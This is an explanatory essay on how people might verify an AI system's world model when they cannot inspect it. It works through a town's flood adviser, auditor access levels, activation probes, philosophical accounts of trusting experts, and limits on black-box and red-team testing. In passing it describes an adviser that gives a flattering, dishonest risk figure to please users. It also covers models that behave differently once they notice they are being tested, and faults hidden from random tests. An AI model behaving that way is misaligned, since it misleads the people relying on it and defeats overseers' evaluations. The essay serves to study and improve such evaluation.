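# Can people verify that an AI system's model of the world is accurate when they cannot inspect it?

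## What there is to verify, and who cannot look inside

AI systems that answer questions, forecast events or plan actions depend on a world model, which is some picture of how the world is and how it will change. People act on this model whenever they take a system's advice, but most of them cannot inspect it. Verifying a world model means establishing with evidence that it is accurate enough to rely on. This is hardest for people outside the company that built the system, who see only its answers, but the company's engineers face a version of the problem too.

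Philosophers call the user's position epistemic dependence, which means believing something on another's word because one cannot gather or assess the evidence oneself. Patients depend on doctors in this way. Similarly, the council of a town on a river might depend on an AI adviser to tell it which streets are likely to flood and whether it would be safe to build houses on the low meadow by the bridge.

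### Written equations and learned prediction

The term "world model" has no settled meaning. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers apply it to learned simulators, video generators and several other things, and defines it broadly as a learned representation of some aspects of an environment that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. A slightly broader definition also includes models that people write by hand. Under that definition, a world model is whatever in a system lets it predict what the world is like or how it will change, whether or not anyone can read it. It doesn't have to be complete. In Zhu's example, a mathematical model of the atmosphere captures what matters for forecasting the weather and leaves out the rest.

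The town could hire an engineer to write a flood simulator. At its core would be simple bookkeeping. The water in a stretch of river an hour from now equals the water there now, plus what flows in, minus what flows out:

S(t+1) = S(t) + inflow(t) − outflow(t)

Further equations would turn rainfall into inflow, and stored water into a height at the bridge. This is an explicit world model. Someone who doubts its results can find the line that converts rainfall to inflow, see that it treats the upper valley as farmland, and object that half the valley is now paved. The simulator may still be wrong, but people can find its errors by inspecting it. *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism* (2026) describes hand-built simulators as transparent but laborious to design and adapt.

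A language model is a different sort of object. Training adjusts it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, so that the probability of a whole passage is a product of such predictions:

p(x₀, …, xₙ) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The formula has no term for a river, but the training text is full of events, actions and their consequences. A system that can sensibly continue "after three days of rain on frozen ground, the river" in thousands of variations probably contains something that represents how rivers respond to rain. This is an implicit world model, which nobody wrote out and which people can only infer from the system's behaviour or internals. Zhu cautions that producing plausible sequences does not imply an accurate model of an action's consequences, and that ordinary language training does not guarantee reliable predictions for unfamiliar interventions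 or over long periods. Raising the embankment by half a metre may be such an intervention.

Writers draw the line between explicit and implicit models in different places. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls a model explicit if it runs an internal simulation of the future, even if that simulation was learned. For checking, it makes more sense to count learned simulators as implicit, since nobody can go through them line by line either.

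A belief here means a state that guides an AI system's predictions and actions as if some claim were true. The term does not imply that the system is conscious.

### What "accurate" can mean

The most obvious measure is the share of correct answers, which requires ground truth, meaning correct answers known independently of the system under test. But accuracy can be far lower in the situations that matter than it is overall. If a town floods on one day in ten years, a system that predicts "no flood tomorrow" every day is right more than 99.9% of the time but misses the flood. Ground truth is also often scarcest for such situations.

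A system's correct answers also don't show how it arrives at them. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, observe that a program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to say such a program has a model of the game. Likewise, a table of past storms and river heights would give perfect answers for every recorded storm but none for a new one. A model has correct structure when its parts correspond to the parts of the world and change as they do. Such structure is valuable because it gives some reason to expect right answers in untested cases, though it doesn't guarantee them. A simulator with all the right equations but a bad estimate of the riverbed's roughness may do worse than the table on recorded storms.

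Another thing to verify is calibration, which is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the claims it holds at 80% confidence should turn out true. An adviser that stated the long-run average, a chance of about 0.03%, every day would be well calibrated but no help in deciding when to evacuate. This is one reason methods for scoring forecasts also reward telling dangerous days from safe ones.

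In practice, a model can be accurate in one of these senses but not another, so people can't judge whether it is accurate until they know what decision it will inform. The council deciding about the meadow needs the adviser to be right about rare, extreme floods in a valley that people have altered, and a good record in ordinary conditions is little evidence of that.

### Accuracy, honesty and verification

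The adviser's world model is accurate if it matches the river, and the adviser is honest if its statements match that model. Honesty here has a thin sense, in which a mismatch doesn't imply an intention to deceive. Verification means the council can tell whether these matches hold, even though it can check neither directly. Discussions of trustworthy AI often treat accuracy, honesty and verification as the same thing, although each can fail while the other two hold.

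Suppose the adviser's training records end before an upstream landowner drained a marsh that used to hold back water. Its world model is now inaccurate because it understates the height of floods, but its statements still faithfully reflect that model. The council's engineer compares its predictions for ordinary winter high water with the gauge at the bridge, finds the river about 20 centimetres higher each time, and concludes that the adviser's model of the valley is out of date.

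Now suppose the world model is right, and the adviser's internal state corresponds to a high risk on the meadow. But its developer trained it partly on users' approval, and the council's questions make it obvious that the council wants to build, so the adviser gives a reassuring figure. A clerk asks again without mentioning the houses and gets a figure three times as high. The clerk finds that the old flood marks on the church wall support the higher figure, so the council can tell that the adviser's first answer was dishonest.

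Verification can fail even when the adviser has an accurate model and reports it faithfully. Suppose the adviser correctly puts the chance of a flood on the meadow at 1% a year, a rival consultant puts it at 3%, and ten years pass without a flood. The probability of ten such years is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, if the adviser is right, and 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74, if the consultant is right. A decade of observation therefore favours the true figure by a ratio of only 1.2 to 1, which gives the council almost no grounds for preferring it to the wrong one.

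Failures can also cancel each other out. If the world model understates the risk and training for caution inflates every stated figure, the council may receive the right number even though the adviser's estimate is wrong and it misreports that estimate. The number will stay right only until one of the errors changes, so a correct answer is weaker evidence about a system than it seems.

### Who can see what

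How much the council or anyone acting for it can find out depends on their access to the system. The table lists the usual levels of access and what auditors call them.

| Level | What it offers | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (black-box) | Sending inputs and reading the answers | Users, outside auditors, developers |
| Output probabilities (grey-box) | The probability of each possible next token, and sometimes limited views of internal activity | Some outside auditors, developers |
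| Weights and activations (white-box) | All the system's internal numbers | Developers, a few outside auditors, and anyone at all if the weights are downloadable |
| Documents and staff ("outside-the-box") | Training data, source code, logs, internal test results, conversations with engineers | Developers, and some outside auditors in part |

Black-box access means being able only to send inputs to a system and see its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares it to crash-testing a car and notes that anyone who types a question into ChatGPT has this access. The outputs sometimes include the reasoning a model writes while working towards an answer, often called its chain of thought. This gives an outsider more evidence, but it is still output from the system, so its honesty is also in question. Black-box tests are also less reliable when a model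 can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, because it may behave differently once the test is over. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluation group Apollo Research raised this concern about the low rates of deception it measured in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

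An auditor who sees only the adviser's answers would have to ask "will Mill Street flood?" about 400 times to estimate, within five percentage points, how often it would answer "yes". If the auditor can also see output probabilities, one query shows how the system splits between "yes" and "no". But these are probabilities of the next piece of text, which may or may not match the probability that Mill Street will flood.

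White-box access adds the system's weights, which are the numbers that training sets, and its activations, which are the numbers the weights produce in response to a particular input. Cen and Alur compare this to inspecting every component of a car. Someone who has the weights can also work out the output probabilities and the outputs, so each level of access includes the ones below it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that access to documents and staff is separate from these levels. A page of documentation might show whether the training data stopped before the marsh was gone, which the weights will not show directly.

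Developers have all of this for their own systems. Outside auditors have whatever developers choose to give them, and the two sides disagree about how much access auditors get and how much they need. Access is often limited and brief. Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days in most cases. For its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) got the model's raw written reasoning as well as its answers, under a non-disclosure agreement that let OpenAI review and approve the published account.

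Outside evaluators gained wider access in the autumn of 2026. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems at Anthropic as the company's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. OpenAI followed in November with four outside organisations. Depending on the evaluation, they may receive anything from model checkpoints and source code to discussions with engineers, according to the company's list quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the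 assessors' scopes were very narrow and that none of them could read the staff's internal messages.

None of this reaches the council, which still has only the answers and whatever auditors are free to publish.

### Why holding the weights is not enough

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the aim of such access is to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company itself understands. Even if this succeeded completely, outsiders would understand only as much as the developer does, and developers cannot simply look up what their systems believe. A large model consists of billions of unlabeled numbers. No engineer wrote a rule about the meadow, and whatever the adviser's network contains about it may be spread over many numbers that also serve other purposes.

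The standard tool for the job is the activation probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity. To look for a belief about the embankment, they would feed the adviser many descriptions of storms, record the activations, and train the probe to tell cases where the water overtops the embankment from cases where it does not. Li and colleagues state formally what success would amount to:

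φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

Here α is the process that turns the world into data, such as gauge readings or text, and f₁ is the part of the network that turns data into activations. The probe is g, and φ is a person's simplified description of the world, in this case "over" or "under". The equation requires a direct description of the river to match the one the probe extracts from the network's activations.

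Without further conditions almost anything would pass, and these conditions make beliefs hard to read. The probe has to be simple, because a complicated one could do the river calculation itself and reveal little about the adviser. The information must also be easier to extract from the activations than from the raw data. Simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map of world geography, so a probe that finds geography inside a language model may be finding what was already in the text. Researchers also need to intervene on the activations and see whether the answers change, because a network can carry information that it never uses.

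Much can remain unsettled even after a probe succeeds. In 2017, for example, Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found that one of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased as accurately as the best purpose-built systems of the time. That is about as readable as a network's internals get, yet Li and colleagues mention a later paper that questioned what part the neuron plays in the network's predictions, with unclear results.

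Researchers face two further obstacles with the flood adviser. First, people must be able to understand and apply the description φ, so researchers can look only for beliefs they have thought of. They would not train a probe for "the drained marsh no longer holds back water" unless they already suspected that the marsh mattered. Second, training a probe requires examples with known answers, and there are few or none for the extreme floods, where the council most wants to know what the adviser believes. A probe that works on ordinary storms may not work on these floods. Researchers can test their methods on a model organism, a model they have trained to have a known fault, but a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose unnoticed.

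More access can also bring more material than people can read. After OpenAI's agents breached the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days on site at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had so much to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and that they rated the agents' judgement and reliability as significantly worse than those of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

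## Philosophical arguments about relying on a source one cannot check

Long before AI systems gave advice, philosophers asked whether people can rationally believe what they cannot check. They had in mind people such as doctors, physicists and witnesses in court. Some of the reasons for trusting such people apply much better than others to an AI system.

### Believing on an expert's word

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) starts from everyday beliefs that people hold without evidence, meaning anything that counts towards establishing that a claim is true. For example, a driver may believe that the car keeps stalling because its carburettor needs rebuilding. A mechanic may have evidence for this, but the driver has only good reasons to think that the mechanic has good reasons. Hardwig argues that this can be enough to make the driver's belief rational.

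Learning that a mechanic has examined the engine gives a driver a reason to trust the mechanic's diagnosis, but this does not strengthen the case that the carburettor is at fault. Hardwig concludes that a chain of people relying on one another must end with somebody who has the evidence itself.

Hardwig argues that people can rationally believe an expert even though they may not have made the relevant inquiry, may be unable to make it, and may be unable to judge or even understand the expert's evidence. In a complex society, more is known that bears on a person's beliefs than anyone could learn alone. If believing without having the evidence were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more, which Hardwig considers absurd. Experts also depend on each other. Hardwig describes a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how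 the team arrived at a given number in it.

This argument answers the complaint that relying on AI is irrational simply because users cannot check it. It doesn't show that people should rely on any particular system, since a layperson still needs good reasons to think the expert has done the necessary inquiry. When the adviser is an AI, it can be unclear who did that inquiry. If the AI passes on a hydrologist's survey of the valley, the chain ends with the hydrologist. But if it learned how rivers behave from millions of documents, perhaps no person has the evidence for its estimate of the risk on the meadow. The chain then ends with the system, and nobody can see whether it has anything that counts as evidence.

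Hardwig says laypeople may reject an expert's word if the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. When experts disagree and laypeople have no way to rank them, he thinks laypeople can do little except suspend belief or choose on a nonrational basis.

### Five kinds of evidence about a source

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful that novices can rank experts. A novice who cannot judge either expert's reasons may still have grounds for thinking one expert's reasons are better. Goldman lists five sources of evidence: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who assess expertise (including formal credentials), interests and biases, and past track records. The council could try all five if its adviser puts the yearly risk of a flood on the meadow at 1% and a consultant puts it at 3%.

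The council will not be able to assess most of the technical arguments, but it can watch how the exchange goes. If the consultant answers every objection and the adviser leaves the consultant's objections unanswered, Goldman would count that as some evidence that the consultant knows more. He warns that quick, smooth answers are weak evidence, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. This warning applies more strongly to language models. A person normally has to study a subject to have a ready answer, but a model can produce a fluent rebuttal whether or not a good one exists, and can usually argue for 3% as smoothly as for 1%. The parts of an argument that outsiders can check are still useful evidence. If the adviser claims that no flood has ever reached the church, the clerk can go and look at the wall.

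Goldman treats credentials as a kind of agreement, since examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners themselves accept. The nearest equivalents for an AI system are benchmark scores and published evaluations, but these are a less reliable guide to how it will do on other tasks. People who pass an examination in flood estimation can usually do simpler related tasks. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) point out in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* that AI models may perform impressively on some tasks and fail unexpectedly on closely related ones.

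A novice can often discover an expert's interests more easily. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The flood adviser earns no salary, but its developer has a commercial interest in making it seem reliable, and auditors paid by the developer may have one too. The council can easily find out who sells the adviser, but the developer's interests would shape the advice through the kinds of answer rewarded in training, which the council will struggle to find out. Goldman is more worried about biases that run through a whole field, because the other experts a novice consults will share them.

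Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. Novices can sometimes check them even in a field whose questions they can't answer, because a statement that is out of their reach at one time can be within it later. In 2000, few people could tell whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there will know. A source that repeatedly gets such predictions right, especially when there were many possible answers, is probably not guessing.

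This reasoning applies unchanged to an AI system, because the novice never has to understand how the source reaches its answers. But it has practical limits. People need outcomes to check the source against, and ten years without a flood would barely help the council choose between 1% and 3%. The source also has to stay the same. Goldman suggests that experts with proven records pass their expertise on to the people they train, but assuming this of a model and its successor would be risky, since a change in training can improve one ability and damage another.

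Some philosophers doubt that novices can get far by judging the experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts that novices have no hope of judging the dispute themselves, but argues that judging the experts will not reliably give them better justified beliefs either. Goldman's verdict is mixed. He notes that a juror, for example, has no opportunity to research the records of rival expert witnesses.

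### When agreement counts

The remaining kind of evidence is agreement, which is the most tempting kind for users of AI because they can put the same question to five systems in a minute. Goldman uses the likelihood ratio to show when this is worth doing. The ratio is the probability of getting some evidence if a claim is true divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds.

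Suppose the council thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that the new embankment is too low, and the adviser says it is too low. If the adviser would say so in 80% of cases where an embankment is too low and in 20% of cases where it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the odds become 1 to 1 and the probability rises to 50%.

Now a second system agrees. Write H for the claim, and X and Y for the first and second systems' asserting it. The combined ratio is

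P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The last bracket is the second system's contribution. It compares how often the second system would agree with the first when the first is right and when the first is wrong. The figures below are illustrative.

| Second system | Agrees when the first is right | Agrees when the first is wrong | Likelihood ratio it adds | Resulting probability |
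|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies the first | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |
| Copies the first at random, 40% of the time | 40% | 40% | 1 | 50% |
| Has much of the same training data | 95% | 60% | about 1.6 | about 61% |
| Independent and equally good | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |

A second source that only copies the first adds no evidence. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is as accurate as the guru, but their agreement adds no evidence for someone who has already heard the guru. To add evidence, a source must be more likely to agree when the first is right than when it is wrong. It might have its own measurements, or it might have checked the first source's reasons for mistakes. Two independent sources like the adviser have a combined ratio of 16, compared with 4 for one such source and any number of copies of it.

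Users of AI rarely know whether the systems they consult are independent of one another. Two products may run on the same model, or one company may have trained its model on another's output. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), of Google DeepMind and Google Research, warn in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that systems with overlapping data and similar objectives may converge on the same ways of framing problems and weighing evidence. Researchers can measure how often different systems make the same mistakes, but a council comparing five answers does not have those figures. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices could assume experts were independent until they had reason not to. Goldman disagreed because experts in the same field often share influences, and the assumption looks even less safe for AI systems.

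Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not true in general and that the formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle can certainly be applied too crudely. Suppose a second developer tested several flood models against river gauges and copied the one that did best. Its system's answers would depend entirely on the copied model, but its choice of that model would be informative. The developer was more likely to copy a good model than a bad one, so Goldman's ratio is above 1. Because dependence alone does not settle what the second source would have done if the first had been wrong, the council should ask about that too.

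### Reliable processes that nobody can inspect

Goldman is also known for process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, adapt it to computer simulations. A simulation may take so many steps that no human could go through and check them all, which philosophers call epistemic opacity. If justification required checking every step, scientists could not justifiably believe their own simulations. Durán and Formanek's alternative, computational reliabilism, drops that requirement:

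If S's belief that p results from m, and m is a reliable computer simulation, then S's belief that p is justified.

Here S is a person and p is a claim about the simulation's results. "Reliable" means more than having been right once. In an example borrowed from Goldman, a good espresso makes it more likely that the next cup will be good if it came from a reliable machine, but not if it was a lucky cup from a bad one.

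They name four sources of reliability. The first is verification and validation. Verification tests whether the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements. The others are robustness (whether differently built models give the same result), a history of successful and unsuccessful methods, and expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak by itself. All four could apply to the town's hand-written flood simulator. The case for relying on the AI adviser is weaker, because nobody wrote down equations that its network is supposed to solve, so verification can test little. Robustness can still support the adviser's results, but only if the models being compared are independent enough for their agreement to count as evidence.

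*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and argues that accuracy is not enough to justify believing a system's output. In 2016 two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people wanted for or convicted of crimes from people with no convictions. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 0.5 is no better than chance. When they assigned the labels at random, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result was not simply overfitting. Durán still denies that anyone could justifiably believe the network's classifications, because criminality is a social and legal category and nothing known about it supports inferring it from a face. His indicators of reliability therefore include technical performance, connection to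 established scientific knowledge, and whether the system has survived debate, testing and replication.

If reliability means mostly giving true outputs, reliabilists also need to explain why the face classifier's score doesn't count. The best explanation is probably that the photographs were the wrong range of cases, and Durán doubts that the accuracy would hold up on larger and more diverse data. But then whether a system is reliable depends on which cases people choose to count. The flood adviser could be right about 99% of all rivers and badly wrong about valleys that people have altered. Durán accepts that reliability may be local. He mentions IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose recommendations in South Korea and Denmark matched local doctors' best judgement only some of the time, despite its reported success in the United States.

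A more basic objection is that somebody has to establish that a process is reliable. In the traditional theory, the process only has to be reliable in fact. One council could then be justified in believing its adviser while a neighbouring council was not, even if both had the same evidence and neither could tell the difference. The theory therefore doesn't help a council choose an adviser, though it may be a good theory of justification. Durán and Formanek address this problem by requiring researchers to have reasons for thinking their methods of checking are reliable. Those methods may be opaque too, so the reasons need further support, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends. Hardwig's chain of experts had to end in someone with evidence. The equivalent here is less clear, but a reasonable candidate is a comparison with the gauge at the bridge, which anyone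 can make.

Critics have also asked how the indicators justify trusting a system's outputs. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, questions how warrant passes from the indicators to the outputs, and whether an artefact's reliability can be separated from its internal features. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) agrees with reliabilists that people can manage the risks of machine learning without making it transparent, but argues that they do too little to explain why their indicators confer reliability. Durán replies that there is nothing mysterious about this, and compares the indicators to the grounds for trusting a microscope, such as the laws of optics, trained users and a scientific community that can reject an observation. But the comparison supports his critics just as much, because optics explains why a microscope shows what is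 there, whereas no comparably developed theory explains when training on text will produce correct beliefs about rivers.

### When to defer to an AI system

Even if a system is reliable, people still have to decide what to do with their own opinions. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) considers "preemptionism", the view that a recognised AI authority's output should replace the user's own reasons altogether. The case for this view is partly arithmetical. Suppose an AI adviser answers yes-or-no questions about flooding correctly 90% of the time and a council 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the adviser will be right on 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of questions, and only the council on 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%. If the council follows its own judgement whenever they disagree, it will be wrong in about four disagreements out of five.

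Lange rejects preemptionism all the same. An authority may have missed something that the user knows, and an opaque system with an impressive record encourages users to assume that it has considered everything. People can become trapped in a community that trusts a bad source, and AI systems can make this worse by shaping what their users see. Users who discard their own reasons may also get none in return, only a verdict. Lange therefore proposes that an AI system's output should be one reason among others, though a weighty one. Users should withhold or reconsider their deference in any of these situations:

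- the question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated;
- evidence suggests that the system is systematically biased or keeps making errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise they should defer. This view is closer to preemptionism than it first appears, since the user's own reasons make no difference unless one of the exceptions applies. The exceptions are still useful because they pick out cases that may belong to the 7%. For example, a councillor who knows a landowner has drained the marsh upstream has good reason to think the adviser's estimate is too low.

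Applying the conditions takes knowledge that many users lack. If nobody on the council has heard about the marsh, the council has no reason to hesitate. The condition about disagreement requires the council to know whether the consultant is as reliable as the adviser, which is the problem Goldman began with. Reliabilists might recommend following whichever is more reliable, but *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) observes that people already use machine learning for high-stakes decisions where it is unclear whether the system or the human is better. Lange concedes that the account is demanding and that few AI systems at the time would easily qualify as authorities. The closest were narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging that had been through rigorous clinical validation.

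Marchal and colleagues describe three properties an AI system would need to deserve trust. It must demonstrate competence, which includes telling established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, and keeping its knowledge up to date. Its claims must be falsifiable, meaning that it can explain its evidence and state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. It must also behave as an intellectually virtuous person would, by being truthful, acknowledging the limits of its knowledge and revising its views.

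Falsifiability would help the council most. An adviser that added "this assumes the marsh above the mill still holds back water" would give the engineer something to check. However, the account has to reflect how the model reached its answer, and Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the written reasoning of current models can be a plausible explanation for an answer already reached. They also expect that where AI comes to know more than people do, evaluators will have to judge the plausibility, testability and internal consistency of its reasoning instead of the accuracy of its answers. This is a considerably weaker standard. A flood model can be internally consistent and still misrepresent the river, so evaluators would have to rely mostly on testability.

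Karnatak and colleagues add that a system's average reliability doesn't justify relying on a particular answer. In their framework, the system must communicate its limits when the user is deciding whether to rely on it, let the user inspect and contest the answer, and treat users and affected communities as people whose own knowledge counts. The last requirement can matter for accuracy as well as fairness, because local people may know things that no one else does, such as the existence of a marsh by a river where they live.

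### Whether there are any beliefs to defer to

These arguments assume that an AI system can be a good or bad source at all. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) reject this assumption for language models in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They describe text generation as a random walk on a graph, where each step picks the next token using probabilities learned from text. They argue that this process distinguishes likely continuations from unlikely ones, but not true ones from false ones. They identify seven differences from human judgement, in grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, metacognition and values, and conclude that language models form no beliefs and have no models of the world. In their view, greater scale makes the output more convincing but does not change this.

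They call the resulting condition "Epistemia", in which plausible language replaces evaluation and users feel that they know something that no one has evaluated. Better accuracy would not cure it, because the harm lies in skipping the evaluation.

Reliabilists can reply that a source doesn't need beliefs. The gauge at the bridge has none, but the council is right to rely on it because its readings follow the height of the water. Marchal and colleagues argue that a system can give justified outputs without understanding or intentions as long as it reliably tracks the truth. Karnatak and colleagues evaluate whether a system functions as if it had the relevant properties, without claiming that it knows or believes anything. Functioning this way is enough for the thin sense of "belief" introduced earlier.

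The random-walk argument also proves less than intended, because it describes the steps from one token to the next but not how the network computes the probabilities for each step. A network that had only memorised common phrases about rivers could produce the same walk on the same graph as one with an implicit world model of rivers. Whether a particular network has such a model is an empirical question, which cannot be settled by describing its output as a sequence of probabilities.

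The complaint about evaluation is harder to dismiss. Hardwig's driver does not evaluate the carburettor either, but the mechanic does, and can lose customers by getting it wrong. An AI system has no comparable stake in its answers. Reliabilists can accept this and still rely on the system if people have evaluated it from outside, as they did with the gauge. They cannot substitute the system's fluency, or its agreement with similar systems, for that evaluation. If nobody has tested the adviser on anything like the floods that threaten the meadow, the council has no reliabilist grounds for believing the adviser's estimate.

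## What theorems say about testing a system from outside

Before relying on its adviser, the council would want someone to test it on floods like those that threaten the meadow. Theorems can help to show how much testing is enough, because they cover every system that meets their assumptions. According to one recent result, testers who see only a system's answers may need an impractical number of tests to notice a serious fault. According to another, a tester can reconstruct a sufficiently capable system's model of the world from its choices, without looking inside. The two results are compatible because the second assumes a level of capability that testers struggle to establish.

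### Faults that random tests miss

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a system that works normally except under some critical condition. The condition need not be exotic. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose tests include very little snow and whose owner drives in snow on nearly every trip. For the flood adviser, it might be heavy rain on frozen ground. Three quantities describe the problem:

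- ε is the probability that a test question involves the condition.
- δ is the probability that a question in real use involves it.
- L is the loss gap, which is how much worse the system's answers are, on average, when the condition holds. Losses run from 0 for a perfect answer to 1 for the worst possible one.

The tester asks m random questions and then estimates the system's average loss in use. Imagine a sound system and a faulty one that answer identically except under the condition. In use, the faulty system's average loss is higher by δL. But all m tests miss the condition with probability (1−ε)^m, and the tester then has the same results for both systems. Any estimate that is close to the truth for one will be far from the truth for the other. Srivastava proves that, whatever method the tester uses, the expected error for at least one of the two systems is no smaller than

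(δL/4)(1−ε)^m

Suppose that rain on frozen ground comes up in 1 in 10,000 test questions but in half the questions the council asks during a hard winter, and that a faulty adviser is always wrong about it and otherwise always right. Then δ = 0.5 and L = 1, so the faulty adviser's average loss that winter is 0.5, while a sound adviser's is 0. After 1,000 random tests, the expected error in the tester's estimate of this loss is at least 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11. Even the best policy has a larger error than this. It reports a loss of about 0.24 if no test finds a failure, and its expected error is about 0.24 with either adviser.

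Meeting the condition at least once, with an accepted chance η of missing it altogether, takes about

m = ln(1/η)/ε

random tests. With ε = 1/10,000 and η = 5%, that is about 30,000 tests, and with η = 1% it is about 46,000. Cleverer statistics cannot reduce these numbers, because tests that miss the condition contain no information about it. The theorem also assumes that a tester who does meet the condition recognises the failure at once. This is optimistic for extreme floods, where the tester may not know the right answer.

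However, this is a worst-case result. Srivastava constructs the faulty system for the proof and does not claim that ordinary training produces systems like it. Ordinary faults often cause errors in other cases too. An adviser that mishandles frozen ground will probably also be a little wrong about waterlogged clay, and an alert tester could notice that.

### What a clean test shows

Most tests of AI systems use far fewer than 30,000 questions. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) works out what tests of various sizes can establish. The paper is about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers, but the arithmetic applies to any kind of failure. If a system fails on a share p of questions, the probability that n independent questions produce no failures is (1−p)^n.

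| True failure rate | 520 questions | 2,100 questions | 10,000 questions | 100,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The first column matches the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and the second matches the size of the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed. A system that fails on one question in 10,000 would show no failures on a test the size of that largest suite about four times in five.

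A clean result still sets an upper limit on the failure rate. Under the "rule of three", a tester who finds no failures in n tests can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. For 520 questions the limit is 0.57%, or one failure in 174. The council might accept that rate for questions about footpaths but not for questions about when to evacuate.

Kaur rejects the view that such tests are close to worthless. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a system fails on 1% of questions or on 0.5%. A run of 520 questions without a failure is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, which is strong evidence for that rate. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same run is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, which is about as weak as the council's evidence from ten years without a flood.

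How much evidence people need depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Suppose the council thinks an adviser is equally likely to be good or bad, and that trusting a bad one would be 100 times as harmful as needlessly delaying a good one. It then needs test results that are at least 100 times as likely from a good adviser as from a bad one. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 tests without an error if the bad adviser's error rate is 1% and the good one's is 0.5%, and about 92,000 if the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%.

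These figures assume that the questions are independent, but test writers often produce many versions of the same question, which provide less evidence than the same number of different questions. If questions come in groups of 25 and results within each group have a correlation of just 0.1, 520 questions provide about as much evidence as 153 independent ones.

The limit also applies only to questions like those in the test. Kaur points out that no number of clean results can establish a limit on the failure rate in use without some reason to think that users' questions resemble the test questions. A system might fail on exactly the questions that users ask and testers don't. Kaur compared two sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This comparison covers ordinary use, and the test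 prompts may be closer to what real attackers write.

### Testers who choose their questions

An engineer who suspects that the adviser mishandles frozen ground can ask about it directly, however rarely it would come up in random tests. Mistakes are harder to find when they occur under a condition that nobody suspects, because the tester has to search for that condition.

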